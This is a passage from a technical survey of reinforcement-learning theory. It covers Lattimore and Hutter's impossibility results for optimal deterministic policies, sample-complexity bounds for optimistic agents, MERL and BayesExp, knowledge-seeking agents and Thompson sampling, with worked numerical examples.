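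Leike reports that Orseau calls this the "good enough effect". Lattimore and Hutter found it somewhat surprising, since Bayesian decision-making is supposed to balance exploration and exploitation in a principled way. The 2013 paper argues that the agent's behaviour is still the most rational, even though it is suboptimal in a certain sense. As with balanced Pareto optimality, this argument is convincing only to someone who accepts the prior.

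### No deterministic policy is strongly optimal

Orseau's proof covers only Bayesian agents, so another kind of agent might still have succeeded. Theorem 8 in Lattimore and Hutter rules out many of the alternatives. Its three parts all concern the class of deterministic computable environments and deterministic policies, in which the history determines the next action.

The first part is that no policy is strongly optimal if the discount function is computable. The proof again uses two environments. In the first, "up" gives a reward of ½ and "down" gives 0. A run of "down" is long if its steps make up more than a quarter of the remaining discount weight. With a discount factor of 0.99, a long run is one of at least 29 steps.

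Each time a strongly optimal agent starts a long run of "down" in this environment, its value is at most $\tfrac12 \cdot \tfrac34 = \tfrac38$, which is $\tfrac18$ below the optimum. If this happened infinitely often, the gap would not tend to zero, as strong optimality requires. So there is a step $T$ after which the agent never again chooses "down" 29 times in a row.

The second environment is the same as the first before step $T$. After that, "up" still gives a reward of ½ and "down" still gives 0, except that the 29th "down" in a row and every later "down" give 1. The agent never chooses "down" 29 times in a row after step $T$, so it sees what it would have seen in the first environment and takes the same actions. Its value is at most ½. Always choosing "down" from now on would give 28 rewards of 0 and then 1 forever, which has value $0.99^{28}$, or about 0.755. The gap is therefore more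 than ¼ at every step after $T$.

For other computable discount functions, the length of a long run can change with the agent's age, but the bounds of ⅜, ½ and ¾ stay the same. The discount function must be computable because otherwise no program could work out when a run is long enough, and the second environment would fall outside the class. The theorem therefore doesn't cover Hutter's incomputable discount function, which is based on program lengths. Lattimore and Hutter thought that some incomputable discount functions probably allow strong optimality, but that these would be pathological.

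The underlying problem is that a strongly optimal agent has to stop exploring at some point, and the environment can change afterwards without the agent noticing. Leike specifies that an asymptotically optimal agent has to explore infinitely often, each time for a whole effective horizon. Shorter trials are not enough, because the reward can come just after they end.

Allowing a small permanent gap doesn't help a deterministic agent. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) defines strong asymptotic $\varepsilon$-optimality, which requires only that, for every $\delta > 0$, the gap eventually stays below $\varepsilon + \delta$. It cites Theorem 8 to rule this out for deterministic policies when $\varepsilon < \tfrac14$, but the proof as printed covers only $\varepsilon < \tfrac18$. An agent allowed a larger gap might be able to make the long runs in the first environment and still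 meet the requirement there, in which case it would not fail in the second.

The proof depends on the policy being deterministic. An agent that randomizes at every step can repeatedly make long runs of "down" by chance, while its value before each run stays close to the optimum. Later work uses this to get around the theorem. Part 1 also rules out optimality in mean for deterministic policies, because without randomness the expected gap equals the gap. *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (Leike, Lattimore and colleagues, 2016) proves that Thompson sampling, in which the agent acts on an environment drawn at random from its posterior, does achieve optimality in mean.

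### No computable policy is weakly optimal

A weakly optimal agent may keep exploring forever, as long as it explores less and less often. The second part of Theorem 8 shows that no computable deterministic policy is even weakly optimal, whatever the discount function.

Given such a policy, we can build an environment that runs the policy's program on the current history, gives reward 0 for the action the program chooses, and gives reward 1 for any other action. The environment is computable because the policy is. The agent gets 0 at every step while 1 is always available, so the gap and its average are always 1.

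An agent might start with "up", then repeat its last action if that action paid 1 and switch otherwise. In the environment built against this policy, the agent alternates between "up" and "down" and never earns anything, while an agent that alternated starting with "down" would earn 1 every time. A cleverer program might notice the alternation, but it would face a different environment, built against it. This construction doesn't work against an incomputable policy because the resulting environment would also be incomputable, and so outside the class.

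Lattimore and Hutter say that this part contains no really new ideas, and they didn't consider the result fatal for artificial intelligence. The hostile environment is about as complex as the agent itself, and most environments are not built to defeat a particular program. But they note that if the environment is itself a learning agent, the two could enter an endless arms race in complexity.

They also pointed out that a computable agent with access to a source of true randomness might escape the argument, since the environment could not predict its coin flips. They left open whether such an agent can be weakly optimal for all deterministic computable environments, and thought it unlikely. (How far beyond computation the theory's agents lie became a research topic of its own after 2015.)

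### When the horizon grows with age

By the third part of the theorem, no deterministic policy is weakly optimal with discount weights $1/(k(k+1))$. This part is the most surprising, because it applies to incomputable policies as well as computable ones.

Under these weights, the next $t$ steps after step $t$ carry half of the remaining weight. In the first environment, "up" now gives a reward of ½ and "down" gives ¼. Suppose an agent chooses "down" from step 1,000 to step 1,999. From step 1,000 through step 1,499, more than a quarter of the remaining weight falls on steps where the agent will choose "down", so its value is more than 1/16 below the optimum. These 500 steps are a quarter of the agent's first 2,000, so the average gap over those 2,000 steps is more than 1/64.

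The same calculation applies to any run that starts at some step $t$ and lasts $t$ steps. A weakly optimal agent can make only finitely many such runs, because infinitely many would bring its average gap back above 1/64 infinitely often.

In the second environment, "down" gives a reward of ¼ until the agent makes another run of this kind, and a reward of 1 from then on. The agent never makes another such run, so its value stays at ½ or less. An agent that chose "down" from step $t$ onwards would get ¼ on half of the remaining weight and 1 on the other half, for a value of $\tfrac18 + \tfrac12 = \tfrac58$. The gap is at least ⅛ at every late step, so its average can't tend to zero.

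With a discount factor of 0.99, the next 69 steps carry half of the remaining weight, whatever the agent's age. An agent a million steps old can therefore run a 69-step test with no noticeable effect on its average. With weights $1/(k(k+1))$, the test would have to last another million steps, and the agent would have to repeat such tests over and over.

Hutter favoured a growing horizon, and the Bayesian agent needed one to be self-optimizing in ergodic Markov decision processes. But in the class of all computable environments, a horizon that grows in proportion to age makes weak optimality impossible. The results differ because in an ergodic process with finitely many states, an agent can explore everything to a given accuracy in a fixed number of steps, while a computable environment can require a longer test each time.

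Lattimore and Hutter expected the impossibility to hold for all computable discount functions whose horizon grows at least in proportion to age. Leike reports a later theorem by Lattimore, covering at least these cases, that no deterministic policy is weakly optimal if, for some tolerance, the ratio of the effective horizon to the agent's age doesn't tend to zero. Lattimore and Hutter also considered dropping the discount, so that the agent maximizes the plain sum of rewards, and requiring that this sum never exceed 1 in any environment. In that setting the negative results still hold, but their positive result, described next, no longer does.

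### An agent that explores in bursts

For geometric discounting, Lattimore and Hutter constructed an agent that is weakly optimal in every deterministic computable environment. The agent goes through a list $\mu_1, \mu_2, \mu_3, \dots$ of these environments and takes as its model the first one that agrees with its whole history. It acts optimally for that model most of the time, but at each step $t$ it starts a burst of exploration with probability $1/t$, and for roughly the next $\log t$ steps it chooses its actions by tossing a coin.

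This schedule explores very little. The first million steps contain about 14 bursts on average, totaling about 100 steps. Since the probabilities $1/t$ add up to infinity, the bursts never stop for good, but their share of the agent's time tends to zero.

The proof that this is enough begins by bounding the number of models the agent can discard. If the true environment is number 40 on the list, the agent can discard at most 39 models, because nothing it sees will ever contradict number 40. The agent might settle on a wrong model, say number 12, that agrees with everything it ever sees. The remaining step is to show that acting optimally for number 12 from then on does as well, on average in the long run, as acting optimally for number 40.

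Suppose the average shortfall does not go to zero. Then it keeps returning to some fixed positive level, so a better plan exists at many steps. Number 12 must be right about what the agent's usual behaviour earns, since otherwise the agent would have found the error by continuing that behaviour. So number 12 must be wrong about the better plan, and the error must show within one effective horizon, because later rewards hardly count.

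With geometric discounting, the horizon is a fixed number of steps $k$, and the bursts eventually become longer than that. With probability one, infinitely many of them begin at steps where the better plan exists. If there are two actions, each of these bursts follows the better plan for $k$ steps by chance with probability $2^{-k}$. This probability doesn't shrink, so eventually a burst succeeds and shows that number 12 is wrong, which contradicts the assumption that the agent had settled on it.

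The growth of the horizon matters in this argument because the bursts have to cover a whole horizon and still take up a vanishing share of the agent's time. Both requirements are easy to meet with a constant horizon. Lattimore and Hutter expected the proof to extend easily to horizons that grow no faster than $\log t$. If the horizon is proportional to $t$, the requirements conflict, because each burst has to last for a fixed fraction of the agent's life so far.

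Weak optimality has no time limit, so an agent can satisfy it even if it takes extremely long to succeed. In the earlier environment, 29 "downs" in a row unlock a reward of 1. Suppose the agent has settled on the model without the unlocking. Coin flips produce a run of 29 "downs" about once in a billion exploratory steps. By step $t$ the agent has made about $(\ln t)^2/2$ exploratory steps (assuming the schedule uses the natural logarithm), so it reaches a billion when $\ln t$ is about 46,000, which makes $t$ a number with about 20,000 digits.

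The agent is also incomputable, because it needs random coin flips and has to find the first environment on the list that fits its history. No program can find that environment, because no program can list exactly those programs that always produce an answer. For smaller classes that a program can list, a computer with a source of random bits could run the agent. Lattimore and Hutter's example is the class of finite Markov decision processes with deterministic transitions and rational rewards.

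The agent tosses coins, but the positive result doesn't depend on randomness, unlike later results that get around part 1. Lattimore and Hutter note that a fixed, algorithmically random sequence can replace the coin flips, giving a deterministic policy that is weakly optimal in all deterministic computable environments. (Such a sequence passes every computable test for randomness, so no program can generate it.) The contrast between geometric discounting and the weights $1/(k(k+1))$ therefore holds among deterministic policies and is due to the discount function alone.

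This agent is consistent with the self-optimizing theorem, even though it succeeds where the Bayesian agent fails. The theorem requires a policy that does well from the Bayesian agent's history, and the burst agent does well only from its own history, in which its bursts have tested its model. If it took over from AIXI after a million steps, it would inherit a history without those tests. Leike calls the self-optimizing theorem a source of great confusion because its best-known statement is not explicit about how the histories arise.

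The negative results, which apply only to deterministic policies, carry over to the larger class of stochastic computable environments, because a policy that fails in one environment fails for every class containing that environment. The positive result does not carry over automatically. Observations from a noisy environment rarely rule out a wrong model completely, so choosing the first environment consistent with the history is much less useful. Lattimore and Hutter believed that an extension was possible but would be messy. They also conjectured that AIXI would become weakly optimal if it explored in similar bursts.

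## 2012–2015: guarantees with rates for finite classes

Asymptotic optimality does not limit how long an agent can take to perform well. The weakly optimal agent that Tor Lattimore and Marcus Hutter built in 2011 might need a number of steps with 20,000 digits to find a reward unlocked by choosing "down" 29 times in a row. Over the next four years, Lattimore, Hutter and their colleague Peter Sunehag found some agents that provably waste only a limited number of steps, mostly for finite environment classes.

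### Counting bad steps

A guarantee of this kind starts from a tolerance $\varepsilon$ and a failure probability $\delta$. Call a step bad if the agent's value there is more than $\varepsilon$ below the best value attainable from the same history. The sample complexity of a policy in a class is the smallest number $\Lambda$ that satisfies

$$P\bigl(\#\{t : V^*_\mu(h_{<t}) - V^\pi_\mu(h_{<t}) > \varepsilon\} > \Lambda\bigr) < \delta$$

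for every environment $\mu$ in the class. In words, the policy almost always has at most $\Lambda$ bad steps in its whole infinite life, and the same $\Lambda$ works for every environment. The definition says nothing about when the bad steps happen. An agent with a sample complexity of 100 may take its hundredth bad step after a billion good ones.

The papers from these years use a discount factor $\gamma$ and don't divide values by the remaining discount weight, so their values run from 0 to $1/(1-\gamma)$. With $\gamma = 0.9$, $\varepsilon = 1$ in their formulas corresponds to a tolerance of 0.1 on the scale from 0 to 1.

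### Acting for the most promising environment

*Optimistic Agents are Asymptotically Optimal* (Sunehag and Hutter, 2012) begins with a finite class of deterministic environments. The agent keeps a list of the environments consistent with its history, removing each one that a percept contradicts. It chooses the environment on the list in which some policy achieves the highest value, and follows that policy. If that environment is removed, it chooses again from those left. The agent has no prior and no separate exploration phases.

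In the earlier lever example, the Bayesian agent with discount factor 0.9 never tries the right lever. The optimistic agent tries it immediately, because pulling it in environment B would yield a reward of 1 forever. If the reward is 0, the agent rules out B and pulls the left lever from then on.

The proof that this works in general is short. The agent never crosses off the true environment, so in a class of $N$ environments it meets at most $N-1$ contradictions. After the last one, everything it sees agrees with the environment it is acting for, so it earns exactly what that environment promises. The true environment is still on the list and promises no more than that. The agent is therefore optimal from that point on, even if it is acting for the wrong environment. (The proof also needs the fact that, under geometric discounting, the most promising environment stays the most promising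 until something contradicts it. Otherwise the agent might keep abandoning its plans halfway.)

So a deterministic policy can be strongly optimal in a finite class, although none can be in the class of all computable environments. There is also a bound on the number of bad steps. Sunehag and Hutter (2015), in *Rationality, Optimism and Guarantees in General Reinforcement Learning*, give it as

$$(N-1)\cdot\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\ln\frac{1}{\varepsilon(1-\gamma)}$$

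The factor after $N-1$ is roughly the effective horizon. If the environment the agent is planning for is not contradicted within the next horizon, the agent receives all but $\varepsilon$ of the value it expected, so the current step is not bad. Bad steps can therefore occur only within one horizon before a contradiction.

The two environments from the impossibility proof differ only in whether 29 "downs" in a row unlock a reward of 1. With a discount factor of 0.99, going down for that reward is worth about 0.755 and going up is worth ½, so the optimistic agent goes down 29 times. If the reward isn't there, the agent rules out the environment that has it and goes up forever. With a tolerance of 0.01 on the scale from 0 to 1, 27 of those 29 steps are bad, and the bound allows 460. The agent does so much better than the 2011 agent because it has only two environments to consider.

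### When percepts are random

A stochastic environment may never contradict the history outright, so the agent needs another reason to discard it. Sunehag and Hutter's agent discards an environment when the probability it gives to the observed percepts falls below a fraction $z$ of the highest probability that any environment in the class gives them. Suppose a candidate environment gives a lever a 0.9 probability of winning, but the true probability is 0.5. Each win multiplies the ratio of the candidate's probability to the true environment's by 1.8, and each loss multiplies it by 0.2. For $z = 0.001$, the agent typically discards the candidate after about 14 pulls.

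The agent may discard the true environment, with probability at most $z(N-1)$, or 0.9% for ten environments and $z = 0.001$. If it doesn't, then for every tolerance there is a time after which the agent has no more bad steps. The theorem gives no bound on how long this takes. Its proof shows only that each environment eventually either fails the test or agrees with the true one about what will happen under the agent's own policy.

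The rate came a year later. Lattimore, Hutter and Sunehag (2013), in *The Sample-Complexity of General Reinforcement Learning*, introduced an algorithm called Maximum Exploration Reinforcement Learning, or MERL. At each step, it looks for the sharpest disagreement among the remaining candidates: the two environments and the policy for which the predicted reward over the next $d$ steps differs most, where

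$$d = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\ln\frac{8}{(1-\gamma)\varepsilon}$$

MERL considers only policies that are optimal for one of the candidate environments. If two candidates assign such a policy values that differ by more than $\varepsilon/4$, MERL follows that policy for $d$ steps to find out which environment is wrong. Otherwise, the candidates roughly agree on the value of all these policies, and MERL takes one step with the optimal policy for the first environment on its list.

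Algorithms for Markov decision processes usually test candidates by estimating transition probabilities, but in the general setting no history ever repeats, so there are no repeated observations to average. MERL instead compares the total reward each candidate predicts with the total reward received. Suppose one candidate predicts 0.8 for each exploration phase and another predicts 0.3, while the phases actually bring 0.5 on average. Both candidates' accumulated errors grow in proportion to the number of phases $E$, while the true environment's errors are due only to chance and grow like $\sqrt{E}$. MERL discards a candidate when its accumulated error reaches $\sqrt{2E\ln(E/\delta_1)}$, where $\delta_1$ is a small constant that depends on $\delta$ and $N$. A few hundred phases are enough to discard the candidate that predicted 0.8.

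Up to lower-order logarithmic factors, the sample complexity of MERL is at most

$$\tilde O\left(\frac{N}{\varepsilon^2(1-\gamma)^3}\,\log^2\frac{N}{\delta\varepsilon(1-\gamma)}\right)$$

On the scale from 0 to 1, the tolerance is $\eta = \varepsilon(1-\gamma)$ and the main factor becomes $N/(\eta^2(1-\gamma))$, which is the number of environments times the horizon, divided by the square of the tolerance.

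The proof first limits the number of exploration phases. Lattimore and colleagues call this the more conceptually challenging part, because in each phase at least one of the two candidates is clearly wrong, but MERL can't identify which. Bad steps can also occur when MERL is not exploring. It then follows a nearly optimal policy, but it may be about to start an exploration phase, which lowers its value. Such steps can't be common, because if a phase is likely to start soon, one usually does, and the number of phases is limited.

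The constants are so large that, for two environments with $\gamma = 0.9$, $\eta = 0.1$ and a 5% failure probability, the full expression in the theorem comes to about two trillion steps. With the same discount and tolerance, the bound for two deterministic environments is 23.

Lattimore and Hutter (2014), in *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Exploration*, brought this down with an agent called BayesExp. It follows the Bayesian policy when the remaining environments make nearly the same predictions as their mixture, and explores otherwise. Its bound is

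$$\frac{416\,N d}{\varepsilon^2(1-\gamma)^2}\,\log\frac{4N}{\delta^2}$$

with a slightly different horizon $d$. In the same example, this is about 30 million steps.

No algorithm can do much better than BayesExp in the worst case. Lattimore and colleagues describe $N$ environments with four states and $N$ actions, where in environment $k$, action $k$ is slightly better than the others in one of the states. Trying one action gives no information about the others, and the number of trials needed to distinguish a slight advantage from luck is proportional to one over the square of the advantage. The 2014 paper's lower bound is of order $\frac{N}{\varepsilon^2(1-\gamma)^3}\log\frac{N}{\delta}$, which BayesExp matches except for one factor of $\log\frac{1}{\varepsilon(1-\gamma)}$.

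Rates for optimistic agents are only partly settled. In 2015 Sunehag and Hutter combined MERL's test with optimistic action and proved a bound of order $N/\varepsilon^2$, up to logarithms, for an agent that cares only about the next reward ($\gamma = 0$). They conjectured that MERL's bound carries over to their agent for larger $\gamma$. They wanted an optimistic version because MERL investigates disagreements that don't affect which option is better. If one option is worth between 0 and 0.3 and another between 0.7 and 0.8, MERL may test the worse option because its value is less certain.

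### Infinite classes with a finite approximation

A bound proportional to $N$ is useful for an infinite class only if a finite number of environments can approximate all the others. Lattimore and colleagues define the distance between two environments as the largest difference between a policy's values in the two, over all policies and histories. If the class is compact in this distance, then for every $\varepsilon$ a finite number of balls of radius $\varepsilon$ covers it. A version of MERL that tests balls instead of single environments has the same bound, except that $N$ is the number of balls and the tolerance is $2\varepsilon$.

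For an agent that cares only about the next reward, the distance between two slot machines is the largest difference between their payout probabilities on any one lever. Fifty balls of radius 0.01 cover all machines with one lever. Covering all machines with ten levers takes $50^{10}$ balls, about $10^{17}$, but an agent that estimated each lever separately would need only about ten times as many pulls as it would for one lever.

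Sunehag and Hutter's 2012 paper has an asymptotic theorem for compact classes, where the distance between environments is based on the probabilities of all events in the infinite future. It gives Markov decision processes with a given number of states as an example of a compact class, which looks like a mistake. If one single-lever machine wins with probability 0.50 and another with probability 0.51, the event that half of all pulls win in the long run has probability 1 for the first and 0 for the second, so their distance is 1. The same is true of any two such machines with different win probabilities, so no finite number of small balls covers them all. A distance based on discounted values avoids this problem because rewards in the far future hardly count.

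### Using structure to reduce the number of mistakes

The general bound can be loose, as the slot machine example shows. Lattimore and colleagues acknowledge that for Markov decision processes their method gives a bound exponential in the number of states, while the true dependence is at most quadratic. One observed transition rules out a large part of the class, but the general bound is derived as if the agent had to rule out environments one by one.

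Sunehag and Hutter recover some of this in the deterministic case by building environments out of laws. A law predicts some features of the next percept, and an environment is a set of laws that don't conflict and together predict every feature. When a law fails, the agent discards every environment that contains it. If percepts consist of 20 binary features that never change, there are $2^{20}$ possible environments, about a million, but only 40 laws, two for each feature (always 0 or always 1). The original bound allows about a million contradictions, and the bound in terms of laws allows 20.

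More recent results with rates also rely on structure. *The Sample Complexity of Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025) covers dynamical systems with continuous states and actions, and measures regret over $T$ steps. Its most general bound is of order

$$T\epsilon^2 + \frac{d_u\ln m(\epsilon)}{\epsilon^2}$$

where $\epsilon$ is a resolution that the user chooses, $d_u$ is the dimension of the agent's input to the system, and $m(\epsilon)$ is roughly the number of candidate systems that are distinguishable at that resolution. The number of candidates enters only through its logarithm, which for a million candidates is about 14. But the theorem is about systems of this type, and doesn't cover arbitrary dependence on the history.

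*Tractable Offline Learning of Regular Decision Processes* (2024) allows dependence on the distant past if a finite automaton can track everything relevant. One of its examples is a maze in which no fixed number of recent observations is enough to act well. The paper proves a sample-complexity bound for learning from previously collected data, so it does not address exploration. A survey, *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (2026), still finds that researchers develop and analyse most methods under some kind of structural assumption.

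### Why the computable class has no common bound

No policy has finite sample complexity for the class of all computable environments. Lattimore and colleagues cite the negative results of 2011 for this, but those results concern deterministic policies. A simpler argument covers both deterministic and randomized policies.

For any policy with two actions, "up" and "down", and any number $n$, there is an environment in which the policy's expected reward is at most ½ at each of the first $n$ steps, while an agent that knows the environment receives 1 at every step. During the first $n$ steps, this environment gives a reward of 1 for the action that the policy is less likely to take after the current history (or for "up" if both are equally likely) and 0 for the other. After step $n$, it always gives 1 for "up" and 0 for "down".

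With a discount factor of 0.99, the next 69 steps carry half the discount weight, so the policy's value is at least ¼ below the optimum (on a scale from 0 to 1) while at least 69 of the first $n$ steps remain. If $n = 1{,}068$, the first 1,000 steps are therefore all bad for any tolerance below ¼. Since $n$ can be arbitrarily large, no number $\Lambda$ works for every environment.

The environment is computable even if the policy is not. Only finitely many histories are possible in the first $n$ steps, so a program can store the rewarded action for each in a table. By contrast, the 2011 environment that always rewards the action the policy does not take worked only against computable policies.

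This is compatible with asymptotic optimality, because each of these environments becomes easy after step $n$. A learner can recover from every one of them, but no single limit on the recovery time holds for all of them. Letting the limit depend on the complexity of the environment doesn't help much. If the policy is computable, the environment's program needs only the policy's program and $n$, and some huge numbers, such as $10^{100}$, have very short descriptions.

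The 2015 paper contains an optimistic agent of this kind, which works through a list of all environments in a countable deterministic class and gradually adds them to the set it considers. Suppose it has added about $\sqrt t$ environments by step $t$ and maximizes only the next reward. Once the true environment is in the set, every mistake rules out some other member, so by step $t$ the agent has made at most about $\sqrt t$ mistakes, plus those from before the true environment was added. Its share of mistakes tends to zero, which makes it weakly optimal without bursts of random exploration. However, if the true environment is the millionth on the list, the agent adds it only at about step $10^{12}$, and until then nothing limits its mistakes. Adding environments faster shortens the wait but allows more mistakes afterwards.

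Leike and colleagues thought that concrete rates were probably impossible for large non-compact classes in general, but some of these classes are easy. Suppose the left lever always pays 1 and the right lever pays according to some computable sequence of zeros and ones. No finite number of small balls covers this class, because any two different sequences eventually differ in the next reward. But an agent that always pulls the left lever never takes a bad step.

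### What the bounds allow in environments with traps

Like asymptotic optimality, sample complexity does not account for what the agent has already lost, and it can even favour policies that enter traps. Suppose one of a million buttons gives a reward of 1 and the others give 0, and the agent also has a switch that sets all future rewards to 0. An agent that searches for the right button may take 999,999 bad steps, while one that flips the switch takes only one. Lattimore and colleagues point out that in some classes the policy with the lowest sample complexity would jump into a trap, which they regard as a failure of the criterion. MERL would not deliberately do this, so its bounds look poor in such classes.

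Optimism can be dangerous when actions are irreversible. Suppose that in the lever example, the first pull of the right lever fixes the agent's reward at 1 forever in environment B and at 0 forever in environment A. The optimistic agent still pulls it at once. It would do so even if A were a thousand times more plausible than B, because it assigns no weights to the environments and considers only the best case. The Bayesian agent that gave A a probability of 16/17 would keep its reward of ½.

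Sunehag and Hutter acknowledge that their bounds show that an agent learns well from experience, but do not directly guarantee good performance. The bounds mean more if the agent can always recover from its mistakes, a condition that later work also used to obtain results about regret. For other environments, they suggest a pessimistic filter: before acting optimistically, the agent rules out every action that would lead to disaster in some environment of its class. In the lever example, the filter rules out the irreversible lever, and the agent settles for ½. In the two-door example, it rules out both actions, so the agent has to reconsider them.

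## 2013–2017: agents that explore enough to become optimal

The weakly optimal agent of 2011 explores at random, and the proof that it works covers only deterministic environments. MERL and related agents handle stochastic environments, but their bounds require a class of environments that is finite or has a finite approximation. Two later agents, BayesExp and Thompson sampling, become optimal in countable classes of stochastic environments, though in different senses. Lattimore's 2013 doctoral thesis contains a version of BayesExp for infinite classes, and Leike, Lattimore, Orseau and Hutter analysed Thompson sampling in 2016. BayesExp takes its exploration method from an agent that ignores reward.

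### Seeking information instead of reward

In *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* (2011), Orseau proposed an agent with no external reward, whose only goal is to explore its world as well as possible. He placed it halfway between Solomonoff's predictor and AIXI. In *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments* (2013), Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter gave a version that also works when percepts are random.

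The 2013 agent maximizes expected information gain. The entropy of the posterior weights, $-\sum_\nu w_\nu \log_2 w_\nu$, measures in bits how uncertain the agent is about which environment is the true one. Information gain is the entropy before a stretch of experience minus the entropy after it. For a policy $\pi$ followed from history $h$ up to step $m$, its expected value is

$$V^{\pi}_{\text{IG}}(h) = \sum_{\nu} w(\nu \mid h)\,\mathrm{KL}_m(\nu^\pi, \xi^\pi \mid h)$$

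where the Kullback–Leibler divergence KL measures how far the predictions of $\nu$ are from those of the mixture $\xi$. A policy is informative if the candidate environments disagree about what would happen under it.

In the lever example, the weights 16/17 and 1/17 have an entropy of 0.32 bits. Pulling the left lever provides no information, because both environments give the same reward for it. Pulling the right lever reveals which environment is the true one, which gains all 0.32 bits. The information-seeking agent therefore pulls the right lever first, while the Bayesian agent with discount factor 0.9 never pulls it.

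Orseau's 2011 agent used a simpler measure, the improbability of its percepts under the mixture. In one variant, the agent maximizes the expected value of $-\log_2 \xi$, which is the entropy of its future percepts. If all environments are deterministic, this is equivalent to maximizing information gain, because a percept can only be surprising if the agent doesn't know which environment it is in. The equivalence fails when environments are noisy. Suppose a third lever returns 0 or 1 with equal probability in both environments. Each pull yields 1 bit of entropy and no information. The entropy-seeking agent prefers this to the right lever's 0.32 bits, and since the outcome stays unpredictable, it pulls the third lever forever. In *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence* (2013), an interview for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Orseau compared this to staring at a detuned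 TV screen forever.

Entropy-seeking can also fail without noise of this kind, because the universal mixture's probabilities may add up to less than one. Leike gives an example with two equally likely environments that may stop. One action produces a percept with probability 0.1, and that percept identifies the environment. The other action produces an uninformative percept with probability 0.5. Without rescaling, the informative action scores 0.43 and the uninformative one 0.5, so the agent chooses the uninformative one and learns nothing.

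Orseau and colleagues proved that the information-seeking agent learns to predict the consequences of actions it does not take, whereas on-policy convergence covers only the agent's own behaviour. If the prior has finite entropy, the agent's expected information gain over its whole life cannot exceed that entropy, so the gain still available must shrink. Once even the most informative policy has almost no expected gain, the candidate environments that still have weight must make nearly the same predictions under every policy. Suppose the true environment has posterior weight 0.1 and no policy offers more than 0.0002 units of information (in natural logarithms). Expected information gain is the posterior-weighted sum of each environment's divergence from the mixture, so the true environment's divergence is at most $0.0002/0.1 = 0.002$. By a standard inequality, the true environment and the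 mixture then differ by at most $\sqrt{0.002/2}$, or about 0.03, in the probability of any event up to step $m$, whatever the agent does.

*On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) reports that both the entropy-seeking and the information-seeking agent are strongly asymptotically optimal in the class of deterministic computable environments. The 2011 impossibility theorem rules this out for reward-seeking agents, but these agents value knowledge instead of reward. The information-seeking agent also avoids inescapable traps, but only because there is little to learn inside them, and it would leave a comfortable place just as readily once it had nothing more to learn there.

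### BayesExp: explore while there is enough to learn

Leike explains why a reward-maximizing agent can't just seek information up to some step and then follow the Bayes-optimal policy for good. The right time to switch depends on how close that policy is to optimal in the true environment, which the agent doesn't know.

BayesExp relies instead on a quantity defined by the agent's own beliefs. It uses a sequence of thresholds $\varepsilon_1, \varepsilon_2, \dots$ that decreases to zero, and repeats the following steps:

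1. Find the largest information gain that any policy can expect over the next effective horizon, with tolerance $\varepsilon_t$.
2. If this exceeds $\varepsilon_t$, follow the most informative policy for that whole horizon.
3. Otherwise, take one step with the Bayes-optimal policy.

Lattimore proved that BayesExp is weakly asymptotically optimal in a countable class of stochastic environments if the effective horizon, of length $H_t(\varepsilon_t)$, never shrinks with age and $H_t(\varepsilon_t)/\varepsilon_t$ grows more slowly than $t$. He and Hutter had conjectured in 2011 that AIXI would become weakly asymptotically optimal if bursts of exploration were added. The BayesExp result comes close to this, although BayesExp's bursts are not random.

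The second condition limits the time spent exploring. Each exploration phase has an expected information gain of more than $\varepsilon_t$, and the total information to be gained is limited, so the number of phases by step $t$ is at most of order $1/\varepsilon_t$. Each phase lasts up to $H_t(\varepsilon_t)$ steps, so the total exploration time is at most of order $H_t(\varepsilon_t)/\varepsilon_t$. With a discount factor of 0.99 and $\varepsilon_t = 1/\sqrt t$, this ratio is 69% of $t$ at one million steps but only 0.14% at $10^{12}$ steps. Between phases, the agent can expect little information from any policy. In the numerical example above, it would misjudge the value of any policy by at most about 0.03, so the Bayes-optimal policy would be within about 0.06 of the true optimum.

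If the horizon grows more slowly than the agent's age, thresholds that meet the condition always exist. With the weights $1/(k(k+1))$, no thresholds meet it, because the horizon is proportional to age even before dividing by $\varepsilon_t$.

### Thompson sampling: act on one hypothesis at a time

William Thompson proposed a different way to explore in 1933, for what researchers now call bandit problems. The version that Leike and colleagues analysed in 2016 also uses tolerances $\varepsilon_t$ that decrease to zero, and has only two steps:

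1. Draw an environment at random, with probabilities given by the posterior weights.
2. Follow an optimal policy for that environment for $H_t(\varepsilon_t)$ steps, then draw again.

The Bayesian agent averages over environments and then optimizes, whereas Thompson sampling finds the optimal policy for each environment and then, in effect, averages over the policies. In the lever example, with discount factor 0.9 and the tolerance held at 0.1, the horizon is 22 steps. If B is the true environment, the agent draws it with probability 1/17 each time, so it pulls the left lever for about 352 steps on average before it switches to the right one for good. If A is true, the agent at some point draws B, pulls the right lever 22 times for nothing, and loses a total reward of 11, after which it never draws B again.

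Committing to one draw for a whole horizon helps when the evidence takes many steps to reach, though here a single pull would have settled the matter. In the earlier pair of environments, which differ only in whether 29 "downs" in a row unlock a reward of 1, suppose that the one where they do is true and has weight 1/17. An agent that drew again at every step would have to draw the true environment 29 times in a row, which has a probability of about $10^{-36}$ from any given starting step. With discount factor 0.99 and a tolerance of 0.01, an agent that commits keeps each draw for 459 steps. It completes the run the first time it draws the right environment, after about 7,300 steps on average.

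In 2010, Pedro Ortega and Daniel Braun suggested Thompson sampling for general reinforcement learning, drawing a new sample at every step. They proved that its action probabilities converge to those of the optimal policy, but only for finite classes and under two technical assumptions that Leike and colleagues call arguably quite strong. Malcolm Strens had proposed keeping each sample for more than one step in 2000, for Markov decision processes.

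### Why its value converges

By the 2016 theorem, Thompson sampling is asymptotically optimal in mean in every countable class that contains the true environment, meaning that the expected gap between the value it achieves and the optimal value tends to zero.

Leike gives an informal argument that is nearly a proof for deterministic classes. If the agent draws an environment that predicts more reward than the true one can give, the agent receives less than predicted, and the drawn environment loses posterior weight. An environment that predicts too little reward may keep its weight while the agent follows its policy. But the true environment also keeps some weight, so the agent continues to draw good policies. These yield more reward than the pessimistic environment predicted, so it loses weight too. The argument is hard to make precise when percepts are random, because low rewards may be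 bad luck.

The full proof starts from on-policy convergence, which means that candidate environments that keep their posterior weight eventually make nearly the same predictions as the mixture about what Thompson sampling itself will experience. The posterior weights also converge. So from some step on, a finite set of environments, including the true one $\mu$, has nearly all the weight, and each of them has weight at least some $w_{\min} > 0$.

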